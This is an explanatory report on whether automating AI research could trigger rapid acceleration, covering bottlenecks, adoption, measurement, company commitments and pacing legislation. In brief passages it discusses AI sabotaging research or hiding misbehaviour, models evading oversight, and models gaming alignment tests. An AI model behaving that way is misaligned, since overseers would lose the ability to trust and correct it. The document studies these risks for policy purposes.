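Suppose a project takes 100 hours, and AI can do 80 of those hours of work ten times as fast. The project now takes 20 + 8 = 28 hours, so it goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI needed no time, the other 20 hours would remain, so the project could never go more than 5 times as fast. Amdahl's law gives the general formula. If AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast, the whole project goes 1/(1 − *p* + *p*/*s*) times as fast.

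Taking over more of the work helps more than doing the same share faster. If AI does 95 per cent of the work ten times faster, the whole job goes 6.9 times as fast, and the limit on the overall speedup rises to 20 times. If AI still does only 80 per cent, making it 100 times faster instead of 10 raises the overall speedup only from 3.6 to 4.8 times.

Amdahl's law assumes that nothing can make up for the slow part. In research, something often can. For instance, a team can run many cheap experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run. Tadepalli's model of automated research allows for this with an elasticity of substitution, which is zero when tasks can't replace each other at all. At Tadepalli's value of 0.61, unlimited AI labour on 80 per cent of the tasks could raise research output about 62-fold, compared with 5-fold under Amdahl's law, so the law's limits may be much too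 low for research.

### Does AI review remove the bottleneck?

Anthropic has already run into Amdahl's law. Once its engineers were merging much more code, human code review became "a new bottleneck". Its staff also come up with far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. Other companies' systems are under strain too. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, received about a billion commits in all of 2025, but 275 million a week by mid-2026.

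AI can also review code. Suppose people can read 100 changes a day and agents write 800. If an AI reviewer approves seven out of eight changes by itself, people have 100 left to read. When the agents reach 1,600 changes a day, the AI reviewer has to approve 15 out of 16. Output can keep doubling only if the share of changes that people read keeps halving, so AI review removes the bottleneck only to the extent that the company gives up human review.

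Some of the work also has to be repaired later. If a company merges eight times as much code with the same rate of serious bugs per line, and AI review catches a third of them, as in Anthropic's test, 5.3 times as many will reach customers as before. To keep incidents at their old level, the agents would have to introduce less than a fifth as many serious bugs per line.

For software that customers depend on, AI review therefore mostly shifts the bottleneck from reading code to repairing it. For research code that nobody keeps, the bottleneck may largely disappear. Researchers would then have to choose among far more possible experiments, and the supply of chips to run them would become the next bottleneck.

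A company can also reorganise its work so it no longer needs the slow step. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, an essay sceptical of sudden takeoffs, gives the example of Indian drug companies in the 1990s, which got around Western research bottlenecks by inventing much cheaper manufacturing processes. But this took years of trials and negotiation with regulators. An AI company can probably reorganise faster, since it needs permission from fewer people.

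### Can thinking replace experiments?

If an AI company had a million automated researchers but no extra chips, its progress would depend on how much more they could learn from each experiment. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using choices that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024.

Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period. A company that can easily replace people with compute will respond by using far more compute per employee, while one that needs both in fixed proportions will hardly change the mix. Whitfill and Wu estimate an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which means that if wages double relative to the price of compute, a company uses six times as much compute per employee. Substitution works in both directions, so a large supply of AI researchers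 could make up for a shortage of chips.

The result reverses if progress depends on experiments nearly as large as the best current models. Such experiments have become more expensive relative to wages because the models have grown so quickly. When Whitfill and Wu count these experiments instead of raw compute, their estimate is −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and their model does not allow negative values. If the true value is zero, adding researchers without adding experiments would not speed up progress. An explosion on fixed chips would then require ideas to get easier to find as algorithms improve, and in that case human researchers could have started one by themselves.

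Neither estimate is strong evidence. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and no yearly figures for research compute. They assumed research compute was always a third of training compute. If the true share was different but constant, the estimates would still hold. But the assumption means that the number of large experiments never changed, which could badly distort the second estimate.

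Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive and suggest giving research teams random amounts of staff and compute. A cheaper test would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

AI might also get around the limit by learning more from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size reliably predicts the full-size result, the same chips can run a thousand times as many tests. Human researchers already rely on small tests, so AI would have to predict full-size results better than they do.

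Agents may also run out of good ideas before they run out of chips. In a METR test that Cunningham and colleagues describe, agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found the first improvements cheaply, but progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars. For human contributors, each further 1 per cent improvement cost about $2,500 in labour. The agents' results come from a single run, and a stronger model might find more improvements.

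### Gains that appear only at larger scale

Better algorithms let a company do more with the same chips, but some may help only if it also has more chips. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) examined an estimate that better algorithms made pretraining 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern model, removed its improvements, and measured how much more compute it needed. Together, the improvements they tested made training only 7.9 times as efficient as with the LSTM, an older kind of network. Adding published estimates for the improvements they didn't test brings the total to less than 100 times.

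Most of the missing gain seems to appear only in larger models. When Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds of network at several sizes, the transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as they set a higher performance target. They can explain a total gain of 3,360-fold by extending the trend to the training compute of 2023. The switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data account for 88 per cent of this gain on a logarithmic scale. Both changes help more at larger scale. The extrapolation is very long, since their largest transformer had only 29 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training).

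If this is right, a shortage of compute would slow algorithmic progress as well as training. It would also make good methods harder to discover, because they would look unimpressive in small tests. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula in which capability equals compute multiplied by either compute or algorithm quality, whichever is smaller. With compute at 100 and algorithm quality at 50, capability is 5,000. Doubling algorithm quality raises capability to 10,000, but doubling it again has no effect unless compute also increases.

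They also offer the counter-argument that companies may have found methods that suit large models because they were building large models, and had little reason to look for others. Automated researchers with a fixed supply of chips would look for methods that get more out of small training runs, as university laboratories already do. Nobody has tested this on a large scale. The answer could decide whether an explosion on fixed chips is possible, because in Tadepalli's simulations none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress produced one, compared with 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

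For now this brake has little effect, because companies are still adding compute quickly.

### Results that are slow to judge

Suppose a new training method takes 10 days to develop and 20 days to test. If AI cuts development to one day, the whole process shrinks from 30 days to 21, so it goes only 1.4 times as fast. A company with spare chips could test many methods at once, but it would still wait 20 days for each result.

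Some qualities are also hard to test at all. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, makes this point in *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), the text of a July keynote. He thinks AI could greatly improve the speed and efficiency of AI models, because these are easy to measure, but he expects much slower progress in creativity, which nobody knows how to measure well. A company might announce that its AI had built a successor when the AI had only done what Narayanan calls "glorified hyperparameter search", automatically trying many small changes and keeping the ones that worked.

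He also said that language models seemed nowhere near making the surprising connections behind great discoveries. AI has since produced groundbreaking mathematics, which is evidence against that claim. It is weaker evidence against his wider argument, because a computer can check a proof.

AI can make some judgements easier by helping to build better tests. Cunningham and colleagues note that companies are only beginning to learn how to make good reinforcement learning environments, and that AI could help design them. This kind of training data could keep improving for a long time, whereas filtering bad text out of pretraining data is probably a one-time gain. But when an outcome takes years, a better test can only predict it.

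### Power and local opposition

Chips need buildings and electricity, and many Americans don't want data centres near their homes. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) reports that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 US projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026. The total for all of 2025 was $156 billion, according to TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed*. Residents complain about noise, pollution, and strain on water and power supplies. Fortune (2026) reports that the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833.

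Legislators in 14 states responded by proposing moratoriums early in the year, and Maine came within one House vote of a statewide ban. New York has since launched the first statewide moratorium on new hyperscale (very large) data centres (Data Center Watch, *Briefing 09/24/2026*, 2026).

The number of affected projects hasn't risen steadily. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports 45 blocked or delayed projects, worth $68 billion, in the second quarter. *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) reports that 16 projects stopped in the third quarter, and *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) puts their value at $64 billion.

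These figures include delayed projects, which may still go ahead. Cunningham and colleagues cite The Economist's count of at least 20 cancellations in the first quarter, far fewer than the 75 projects that opponents blocked or delayed. EconoTimes' *Later U.S. Data Center Plans Face Greater Regulatory Risk After 2027* (2026) reports at least $260 billion of cancellations in 2026, but that total probably includes delays because it is close to the sum of the three quarterly figures.

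Even large losses of new computing capacity might not slow AI much. If a quarter of each year's new capacity never appeared, the world's AI computing capacity would grow 2.1-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold, and a 2.5-fold increase would take about two and a half months longer. The leading companies could avoid some of that delay by outbidding other users or building in friendlier places. TechRadar reports that developers are also suing to overturn local decisions and have won some cases.

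EconoTimes adds that most projects planned for 2027 are already progressing, while those planned for 2028 and later face more regulatory risk. More capable AI may not reduce that risk much, since it can't make people support a new transmission line. It could even increase opposition if people blame AI for job losses.

### Why most firms have barely changed

The revenue and data loops also depend on customers. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69 per cent of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Executives used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

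The executives surveyed expect larger but still small effects over the next three years. On average, they predict that AI will raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and cut employment by 0.7 per cent. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026), a summary of the survey, reports that firms expect about two-thirds of those cuts to come from hiring fewer people. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), based on another survey of executives, also found little sign of a near-term fall in total employment, though larger companies expected to reduce their workforces.

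Yotzov and colleagues' survey ran from November 2025 to January 2026, when use of coding agents was starting to grow quickly. OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenues can grow rapidly while most executives see no effect from AI, because even $105 billion a year is only about 0.1% of the world's yearly output. Slow adoption has therefore weakened the revenue loop little so far. It would weaken the loop more once AI companies needed trillions of dollars a year, which they could hardly earn from programmers alone.

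*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) gives the best-known explanation for slow adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor also call electricity and the internet normal, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. In their account, researchers improve the underlying methods, companies turn them into products, and early users try these out. Organisations then take decades to rebuild their work around the technology.

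Their main example is the electric factory. Early factory owners replaced the steam engine with an electric one and gained little. The large gains came when factories put power wherever it was needed and rearranged the building around the assembly line, which also required new training, hiring practices and labour laws. This took about 40 years. In his keynote, Narayanan said that the equivalent reorganisation for AI had hardly begun, even in software.

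O'Reilly quotes a more recent example from Narayanan. According to Altman, before GPT-5 came out in 2025, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's free users and 7 per cent of its paying users used reasoning models on a given day, even though these more capable models were available.

#### What Narayanan and Kapoor have added since

Many readers became more sympathetic to the essay after GPT-5 disappointed them. Narayanan and Kapoor warned against this in a guide on their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, because one product release is weak evidence about how a technology will develop over decades.

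The 2026 keynote also reports that Narayanan's team found agents' accuracy rose sharply over about two years, while their reliability rose by only 5 to 10 percentage points. One agent with a 70 per cent success rate may always succeed on the same 70 per cent of tasks, while another with the same rate may fail unpredictably on any task. A company can safely delegate the tasks the first agent always completes, but it has to check everything the second one does.

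Narayanan also divides software engineering into deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering something the engineer can take responsibility for. He estimates that writing and debugging code was about a third of the work even before AI. By Amdahl's law, infinitely fast coding would then make an engineer at most 1.5 times as productive. Anthropic's research staff reported a median gain of 4 times, so they greatly overestimated it, their work contains more coding, or AI already helps with the other parts.

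#### The critics

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) asks whether AI is really normal. According to Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI as Normal Technology*, Thompson finds the slow effects on jobs consistent with their view, but thinks AI is abnormal because dangerous abilities can emerge that even its developers didn't expect. They reply that society can strengthen its defences, but accept that an attacker can do harm with AI without waiting for organisations to adopt it.

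An AI company doesn't have to wait for them either, and its own researchers have been reorganising their work around AI for more than a year. So the essay's argument about diffusion is much stronger against rapid economic change than against a rapid rise in capability.

Narayanan largely accepts this distinction. He says the framework holds unless a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement makes future effects very different from past ones. He thinks a company could achieve some form of recursive self-improvement in the lab, but that this wouldn't suddenly put everybody out of work. In his view, regulation, unreliable agents and gaps in knowledge of particular professions would still slow adoption.

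Other critics dispute more of the essay. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that Narayanan and Kapoor understate AI's impact despite saying that they don't. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog, which published its own reply to the essay, sees a deeper disagreement. If successive generations of runners cut the mile record by 4 seconds, then 2, then 1, and so on, the total improvement would never exceed 8 seconds. The commenter reads Narayanan and Kapoor as expecting AI's self-improvement to approach a limit in the same way, but thinks AI may well escape this pattern. The analogy doesn't settle the dispute, which depends on whether the loops pass the threshold.

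#### The bill for training

Technologik argues that slow adoption would eventually hold back capability too, because spending by real customers has to justify the cost of training. The essay quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said "I can't buy $1 trillion a year of compute in 2027", even though he could imagine revenue continuing to grow tenfold a year. Suppose a company with $10 billion in revenue orders $100 billion of compute for the following year. If its revenue grows only fivefold, it has $50 billion to pay a $100 billion bill. A cautious company therefore orders less compute, so uncertainty about adoption can slow the revenue loop even before any customer declines to buy.

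Investors can cover such a gap for a while, but slow adoption could still limit the compute available for experiments a few years later, when automated researchers might need it most.

### Which brakes might last?

The durations below are rough judgements from the evidence above, and they leave out deliberate restraint and the caution that follows accidents.

| Brake | Loop it slows most | How long it may last | Would more capable AI weaken it? |
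|---|---|---|---|
| Human review and judgement | Development | Months or a few years | Yes, if companies trust AI to do the judging |
| Compute for experiments | Development | As long as progress depends on large experiments | Partly, by learning more from small ones |
| Gains that need scale | Development | Whenever growth in compute slows | Perhaps, by finding methods that suit small training runs |
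| Slow or costly checking | Development and data | Years for some skills | Partly, through better tests |
| Power and local opposition | Revenue, because money buys less compute | Years, with more risk in the US from 2028 | Very little |
| Slow adoption | Revenue and data | Decades for a full reorganisation of work | Partly, by becoming more reliable |

The longest-lasting constraints mostly affect the slower loops. Adoption could take decades, but a few companies could still automate their research within years. Those companies can remove human review more easily than any other constraint, and they have a strong commercial reason to do so.

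Limited compute for experiments is harder to get around, and it links the two groups. If customers adopt AI slowly or data centres take longer to build, companies will have fewer chips, and their automated researchers will have to wait longer for results. An acceleration could therefore begin while chips are plentiful and slow later, unless AI can by then make progress with much less compute.

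## Could people see it coming and stop it?

A chip shortage slows AI development whether or not anyone wants it to, but a deliberate slowdown requires someone to notice first that the loops are getting stronger.

### What to measure

Whether progress passes the acceleration threshold depends on how much extra research a company gets from each improvement in its models, and there is very little direct evidence about that. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 less direct measures, including familiar ones such as benchmark scores and staff surveys, and others that would come from a company's own records.

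| Measure | What the company would record | Possible warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Capital share | Compute as a percentage of all AI research spending | It rises |
| Use of compute | How much goes to each research activity | More goes to running AI inside the company |
| Researchers' time | Hours spent on each activity | People check less while AI produces more |
| Permission list | What AI may do, and with how much human approval | AI may do more without approval |
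| Oversight reviews | Defects in AI-made work, by how closely people had checked it | More defects get through |
| Subversion incidents | Attempts by AI to sabotage research or hide misbehaviour | They become more common or more serious |

The permission list is the measure best suited to the deployment argument. In the invented company, each addition to the assistant's list looked minor, but a manager who saw the whole list might have noticed that the assistant was now helping to run the research.

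Any one of these measures can mislead. Suppose a company spends $70 million on compute and $30 million on staff. If chip prices increase by 30 per cent, the capital share rises from 70 to 75 per cent even though nothing more has been automated. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading the measures together. For example, AI's growing involvement in important decisions is more worrying if defects in its work are also increasing.

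One concern is the "oversight gap", the difference between the oversight research needs and the oversight it gets. If agents' work needs 100 hours of checking a week and staff do 80, the gap is 20 hours. If the agents then produce twice as much with the same error rate, their work needs 200 hours of checking, and the gap grows to 120 hours if staff still do 80. Automation can also narrow the gap, because agents leave detailed logs, AI can help with the checking, and researchers who no longer write code have more time to review it. But those researchers may spend the time making models more capable instead.

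### Why experts may still disagree

Better measurements may not settle whether an explosion is coming. CSET's report draws on a July 2025 workshop with people from AI companies, government and universities, who had four different pictures of automation in mind:

- **Explosion:** AI takes over more and more of the work, and the boost to productivity grows from perhaps 20 per cent to 10-fold, 100-fold and beyond.
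- **Fizzle:** automation continues, but each round of research yields too little to keep capability growing quickly.
- **Amdahl's law:** some tasks resist automation and hold back the rest.
- **Expanding pie:** people keep finding new kinds of necessary work that AI can't yet do, so progress may be very fast while people remain central to it.

All four predict that, in the early stages, AI will do more of the work and researchers will get more done. CSET gives the example of models that struggled to use a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress saw this as a lack of general intelligence, while people who expected fast progress could blame poor software tools and predict a jump once the tools improved. News that AI has automated more tasks is just as ambiguous, because the easiest tasks may have been automated first.

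The most informative evidence may also come late. CSET ranks research work in four levels, from easiest to hardest: engineering, running experiments, coming up with ideas, and setting strategy. Data on the hardest work might not appear until shortly before full automation, so CSET suggests watching how quickly AI moves from each level to the next. That would help, though it gives forecasters only three intervals. In January 2026 CSET knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels. Epoch AI's InnovationEval has since begun to test whether AI can come up with ideas.

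AISI also wants evidence that would help governments and the public keep track. It points out that as AI does more of the work, each generation of AI has more influence over the next. That is a reason to measure how AI systems that do research behave, as well as how fast they work.

### What companies publish

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its compute. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI systems were completing 26 per cent of this research with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier.

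The increase is startling, but its effect on speed could be modest. If that 26 per cent took people no time and they did the rest as before, then by Amdahl's law the whole process would be at most 1.35 times as fast. The real gain may be larger, because AI also helps people with the other 74 per cent.

OpenAI has published an "RSI Index" that measures how well its models do AI research tasks, such as repairing research systems and improving training recipes. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9 per cent, compared with 41.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. Huxiu warns against treating the score as a pass rate or as progress towards full self-improvement, because OpenAI hasn't published the full set of tasks or their weights.

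Commercial secrecy limits all of this. Salvaggio (2026) explains in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic redacted parts of METR's assessment because the evidence might help competitors develop similar techniques. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report sensitive figures to governments confidentially, possibly as industry-wide totals. The public would still have to rely on other people's judgement, but those people wouldn't work for the company.

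### Where somebody could decide

A measurement is more likely to lead to a decision if a company has agreed in advance what it will do when the measurement reaches a certain level. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 defined the critical level for self-improvement as either a superhuman research agent or several months in which a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. At that level, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. The speed test would give a late warning, since three months at five times the 2024 pace would produce as much progress as 15 months at the 2024 pace.

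Anthropic's 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy* set two thresholds. The lower was an AI system that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and the higher was roughly two years of progress in a single year. METR estimates that Anthropic's pace has about doubled, which is close to the higher threshold, but METR used a later baseline and credited AI with only part of the speed-up. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.

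The newer measures have no such consequences attached, so a rise from 26 to 60 per cent would not require any particular response. In October 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reported that neither Anthropic nor the other company it discusses had proposed levels at which their published metrics would trigger limits.

Some legal duties already cover models that a company uses only internally. California's SB 53 requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must send summaries to the state's emergency services office every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, but they don't have to wait for approval. CSET noted in January that the early transparency laws don't focus on signs of automated AI research.

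*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals that Congress had before it by December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

- **The FRONTIER Act** is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- **The MONITOR Act** would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
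- **The SAFE AI Act**, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. This is a change for the FRONTIER Act, whose sponsors originally wanted uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Parekh's *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026) notes that Democrats take control of both houses in January, so the bills may change again.

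The White House is moving sooner on auditing. Its SI Force has given leading developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues.

### Why blocking a release isn't enough

Keeping a model from the public weakens the revenue and data loops, but the company's researchers can still use it to build the next one, so the development loop continues.

Approval before release is therefore a good way to protect the public from a dangerous product, but it does little to prevent a capability explosion and could even hide one. CSET warns that research might accelerate in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems start operating outside the company.

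To slow the development loop, a rule has to cover what a company does with a model before release. The SAFE AI Act's limits on capability growth could do this, and so could a rule about when a new model may start working on its successor.

### The proposals to slow down

In the July 2026 open statement *Pacing the Frontier*, employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They were mainly asking for the means to slow down.

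In September, Dario Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that policymakers' reactions were mixed.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and control over the overall pace. Amodei still rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he believes companies can build it safely.

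The speed limit is a waiting period before a much stronger model is allowed to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, reports that Amodei proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has started with 14 days for itself. The company has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

In Burtsev's model, with a reproduction number of 1.2 and a three-month development cycle, a gain takes at least 11 months to double. Adding a 14-day wait to every cycle raises that minimum to 13 months, and adding 60 to 90 days raises it to between 19 and 23 months. These estimates are rough, and they probably overstate the delay because older models would keep helping with research during the wait.

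The reproduction number would still be above one, so gains would keep compounding. But a wait in every cycle would stop each cycle's length from shrinking towards zero. By Ord's result, this rules out the most extreme kind of explosion, in which capability reaches infinity by a fixed date.

The rule's effect depends heavily on what counts as "much stronger". Suppose the wait applies only to a model that scores at least five points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index than the one before. A company could then gain 12 points through three four-point upgrades without ever waiting. To cover such small steps, on which the deployment argument depends, the rule would have to compare each model with the last one that went through the wait.

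### Rivals, verification and self-interest

A company that waits when its rivals don't may lose its lead. Suppose it is six months ahead of an equally fast rival. If it waits 75 days in every generation and the rival doesn't, the lead disappears during the third generation. With a wait of 14 days, the lead lasts for about 13 generations, which may be one reason Anthropic chose a shorter wait.

An American law could bind all American companies, but not Chinese ones. Amodei therefore wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. The two governments have agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is useful but much more limited than an agreement on how fast to develop AI.

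Any agreement also needs checking. A research agent can look much like any other coding agent, so satellite images of a data centre won't show whether a company is respecting the wait. Inspectors would need access to the company's records. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to what its own risk-assessment teams have.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is too early to talk about verification. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether increasingly powerful AI might try to undermine human control, and good scores on alignment tests may only mean that training taught models to game them. This is a serious problem for deciding at the end of the wait whether a model is safe, but less so for checking that the wait took place, since reliable logs could show when a model first worked on its successor.

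Slowing down is at least possible. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety after the recent incidents. But these were decisions by individual companies, and their rivals could benefit from them.

The political objection is that the rules would suit the company proposing them. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that an unrestrained race is dangerous but asks why the industry should police itself, especially when Anthropic is currently winning.

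Anthropic could benefit, because the leader stays in front if every company slows down equally, and a large company can afford audits more easily than a small one. But the waiting period would also disadvantage the leader, because it applies first to whoever has the strongest model. Karpf's objection supports letting public officials set the rules more than it supports having no rules.

### Taking the work back

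If the warning comes in time, a company that decides to rely less on its agents can switch them off quickly, as OpenAI did when it shut down a training service in July. But its staff may struggle to replace them.

Anthropic quotes an employee who had written no code for about five months. Another employee says colleagues used to ask each other for small favours, such as getting a script to run, and calls each request that now goes to Claude "a lost bid for human collaboration". Those favours probably taught people how their colleagues' systems worked. Chan and colleagues warn that researchers who are less involved in the work could lose the detailed knowledge they need to find errors.

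Skills can fade quickly. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Doctors working without AI found at least one adenoma in 28 per cent of examinations before the clinics introduced it and in 22 per cent afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the drop.

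New staff may never learn the skills. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) report an experiment in which programmers learned to use an unfamiliar software library with or without AI. Those with AI averaged 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for the others. The experiment covered a single library in a short session, so it is weak evidence about experienced engineers.

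Going back to manual work also reduces output. If agents double what each person gets done, a company without them needs twice as many people to keep up. Many programmers already dislike working without agents, which is one reason METR's trial ran into problems.

Slowing AI research, though, is meant to lower output, and a company can leave an experiment undone. It can't neglect a chat service that millions of people use or a cluster that has just crashed, so the skills most worth preserving are those needed to keep existing systems running safely. A company could practise by having people run a cluster without agents for a few days every quarter. It would lose some output each time, but it would find out before an emergency what its staff had forgotten.

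Some systems have an automatic fallback, so they don't depend on people keeping their old skills. Google's cooling AI, for example, can fall back on conventional rules. A fallback for coding agents would be harder to build because they do a much wider range of work. It would be easiest to build while engineers still remember how the systems worked without agents.

Financial commitments are harder to reverse. Anthropic has to pay most of its suppliers for the compute it has committed to, whether or not it lets its agents do research. It could use the chips to serve customers during a short pause in that research, but a long pause would put pressure on its managers to restore the agents' permissions.
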